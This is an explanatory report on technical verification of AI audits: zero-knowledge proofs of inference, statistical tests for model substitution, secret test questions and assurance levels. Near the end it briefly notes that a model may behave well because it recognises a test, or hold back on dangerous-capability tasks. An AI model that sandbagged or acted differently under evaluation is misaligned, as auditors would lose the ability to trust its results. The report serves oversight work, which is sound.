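A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In an audit, it would show that the model matching a given cryptographic commitment produces a particular answer to a particular question. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights or trust a chip manufacturer.

The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. After the model answers, a program turns the calculation into a huge set of equations that all hold only if every step was correct. It then combines them into a check at random points, which would almost certainly fail if even one equation were false. Random numbers mask the weights during this check. For a related system without the masking, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 2⁻¹⁰³, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

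Anthropic and several academic and industry partners released the best-known system, FlashProve, in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, and that one H100 can then prove about 110 tokens per second. Each request of 1,024 tokens produces a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

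Proving an answer takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. Proving every answer would be far too expensive for a company, but the computing would be a minor expense even in an AAL-1 audit. At these rates, one GPU would take about 2.6 hours to produce proofs for 1,000 test questions of 1,024 tokens each, and checking them would take less than five hours.

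Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time, which rules out long conversations and most tests of AI agents. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture. Anthropic withholds details of its architecture even from METR, so it would have to disclose them to use FlashProve on Claude.

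The proof also applies to a modified copy of the model. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, so their results can vary slightly with the hardware and software. A proof needs an exact answer, so FlashProve uses a version that calculates with whole numbers and doesn't choose words at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's preferred words and none matched throughout, so a mismatch doesn't show that a developer has swapped models. To prove that users get the audited model, a developer would have to serve them the whole-number version or accept a looser check that gives weaker assurance.

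Sable can handle longer texts. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. But Sable's whole-number version of the model chose the same next word as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them could reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable mainly for models whose weights are already public.

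Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed by proving only a random part of each calculation. In Lim and Yong's system, the developer commits to the intermediate results of every part before learning which parts it must prove. Someone other than the developer must make the random choice. Proving five of the 163 parts of a Llama 2 70B calculation took 1,259 seconds. The first and last parts are always among the five, so the chance of catching a single false part elsewhere was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. If the same fault were present every time, 160 separate audits would have a 95% chance of finding it.

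Song's system works with the decimals that commercial models already use, so developers wouldn't have to serve a different version. But this requires a wide tolerance. At the default setting, the system is guaranteed to catch a developer only if at least half of the computation or half of the generated words break the rules. Lowering that threshold from half to a tenth makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. The system could expose a developer who replaces an expensive model with a cheap one, but it might miss smaller changes, which can also make a model more dangerous. So far, Song has produced complete proofs mainly for very small models.

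A proof can also cover a test result. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) certify properties that the auditor chooses, without showing the auditor the weights. Proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking the proof took less than half a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system for DeepSeek-V3, which is larger than Llama 4 Maverick, but calls the work computationally intensive.

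These proofs depend on software that may contain errors. Anthropic verified FlashProve's security properties using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. That verification doesn't guarantee that the fast checking program matches the design, but the code is public, so an auditor who doubts Anthropic can examine it. The auditor should publish the commitment of the model it tested. Otherwise, customers would have to get it from the company they were trying to check.

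### Comparing the answers

An auditor can check for a substituted model without the developer's cooperation. It sends the same questions to the audited model and the public one many times and measures how much their answers differ. Because models choose words partly at random, even one model's answers vary between batches. The auditor measures that variation too, and flags a possible substitution if the two models differ by more.

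In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) present a test that detects changes to a model from its answers. With an average of only ten answers per question, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against a range of changes. They ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. Providers may compress or adjust a model to save money or add features.

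Replacing a model completely is the easiest change to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) outperformed earlier methods at detecting complete replacement in experiments with five open models of up to 11 billion parameters. Partial replacement is harder to detect. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the chance of detecting a provider that used another model for 10% of requests ranged from 33% to 100% across four sets of tests with 200 queries.

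Repeating the comparison catches more substitutions but also produces more false alarms. If each monthly check has a 33% chance of catching a substitution, 12 checks have a 99% chance of catching it at least once. But if each check also has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest developer, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 46%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that two services running the same model could look different just because they used different software. An auditor should therefore respond to an alarm by asking for better evidence, such as a signed report from secure hardware.

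### Secret questions

All these tools can certify a score that means very little if the developer trained its model on the test. The simplest protection is for the auditor to keep the questions secret. Test questions often leak into training data even when nobody intends to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

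An auditor's test questions usually stop being secret the first time they are used, because a model on the developer's machines receives them as readable text. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the auditor has to trust that promise. A secure enclave largely solves this problem, which was the main purpose of the Google pilot. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

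Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to challenge an unfair test. The auditor could publish a hash of the questions beforehand and let an independent expert review them if the developer objects. The expert could use the hash to check that the auditor hadn't replaced the questions after seeing the answers. A developer can still prepare its model for a familiar style of question without knowing the exact wording, so auditors need to vary the style as well.

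### What a valid proof leaves out

| Tool | Is the tested model the released one? | Did the reported test run? | Are the records unaltered? | Are they complete? | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and sealed logs | Only if an outsider checks which file is running | No | Yes, once sealed | No | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if it also serves the public | Yes | Yes, for signed results | No | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
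| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes, for public answers that carry a proof | Yes | Yes, for proved answers | No | DeepSeek-V3, or Llama 4 Maverick at practical speed |
| Statistical comparison | Evidence, but not proof | No | No | No | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Secret questions | No | No | No | No | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in secure hardware |

These tools can show that a test ran as reported, but not whether the developer withheld worse results. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best score. The developer could have provided a valid proof of that score. If 27 unsafe versions each had a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, there would be a 94% chance that at least one passed, and the developer could give the auditor a valid proof of that result.

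A developer could commit to a numbered list of tests before running them, so that the auditor would notice a missing result. But it could still run tests that weren't on the list. To rule that out, an auditor would have to account for all the computing power the developer used and match it to declared work. Brundage and colleagues call this technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take claims about computing on trust. A hidden safety test would be particularly hard to find because it uses far less computing power than training a model.

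Technical verification also can't establish whether the test was the right one. A filter may pass because the questions were too easy. A model may behave well because it has recognised the test, or score badly on dangerous tasks because it is holding back. The proof would be valid in each case, since the model did give those answers. A proof about a model can't show what staff did, so auditors still need interviews and incident records.

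### The distance to AAL-3 and AAL-4

When Brundage and colleagues published their assurance levels in January 2026, secure hardware had protected both sides' secrets only in tests of small systems. Their example was a pilot by Anthropic and Britain's AISI that used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of test data. By November, Google had run a commercial model this way, and FlashProve had produced proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Infobae, an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its average rate.

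Progress is so fast that forecasts are risky, but AAL-3 requires much more than proofs of individual answers. Its auditors also need cryptographic evidence of where logs and computing records came from, such as a "proof of training". Liang and colleagues think that proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical. Their method checks the finished model instead, so it couldn't reveal a second model that the developer had trained in secret.

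AAL-4 would also require physical tests that destroy samples of the company's hardware to look for tampering, and several audit teams that don't depend on the same tools or suppliers. The Google pilot was far less independent, since Google supplied the model, ran the cloud and verified the hardware's report. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was possible by early 2027, which now looks too optimistic. AAL-4 by late 2027 is doubtful unless someone finds a practical way to account for all of a developer's computing.

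Auditors can use the parts that already work before the higher levels are ready. The auditors that six companies must hire by 31 December could publish the hash of each model they test, ask their secret questions inside secure hardware that the developer doesn't control, and compare the public model's answers with the audited model's every month. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, current methods can prove which version of a model is running. Together, these checks would make it much harder for a developer to show its auditor one model and its customers another.
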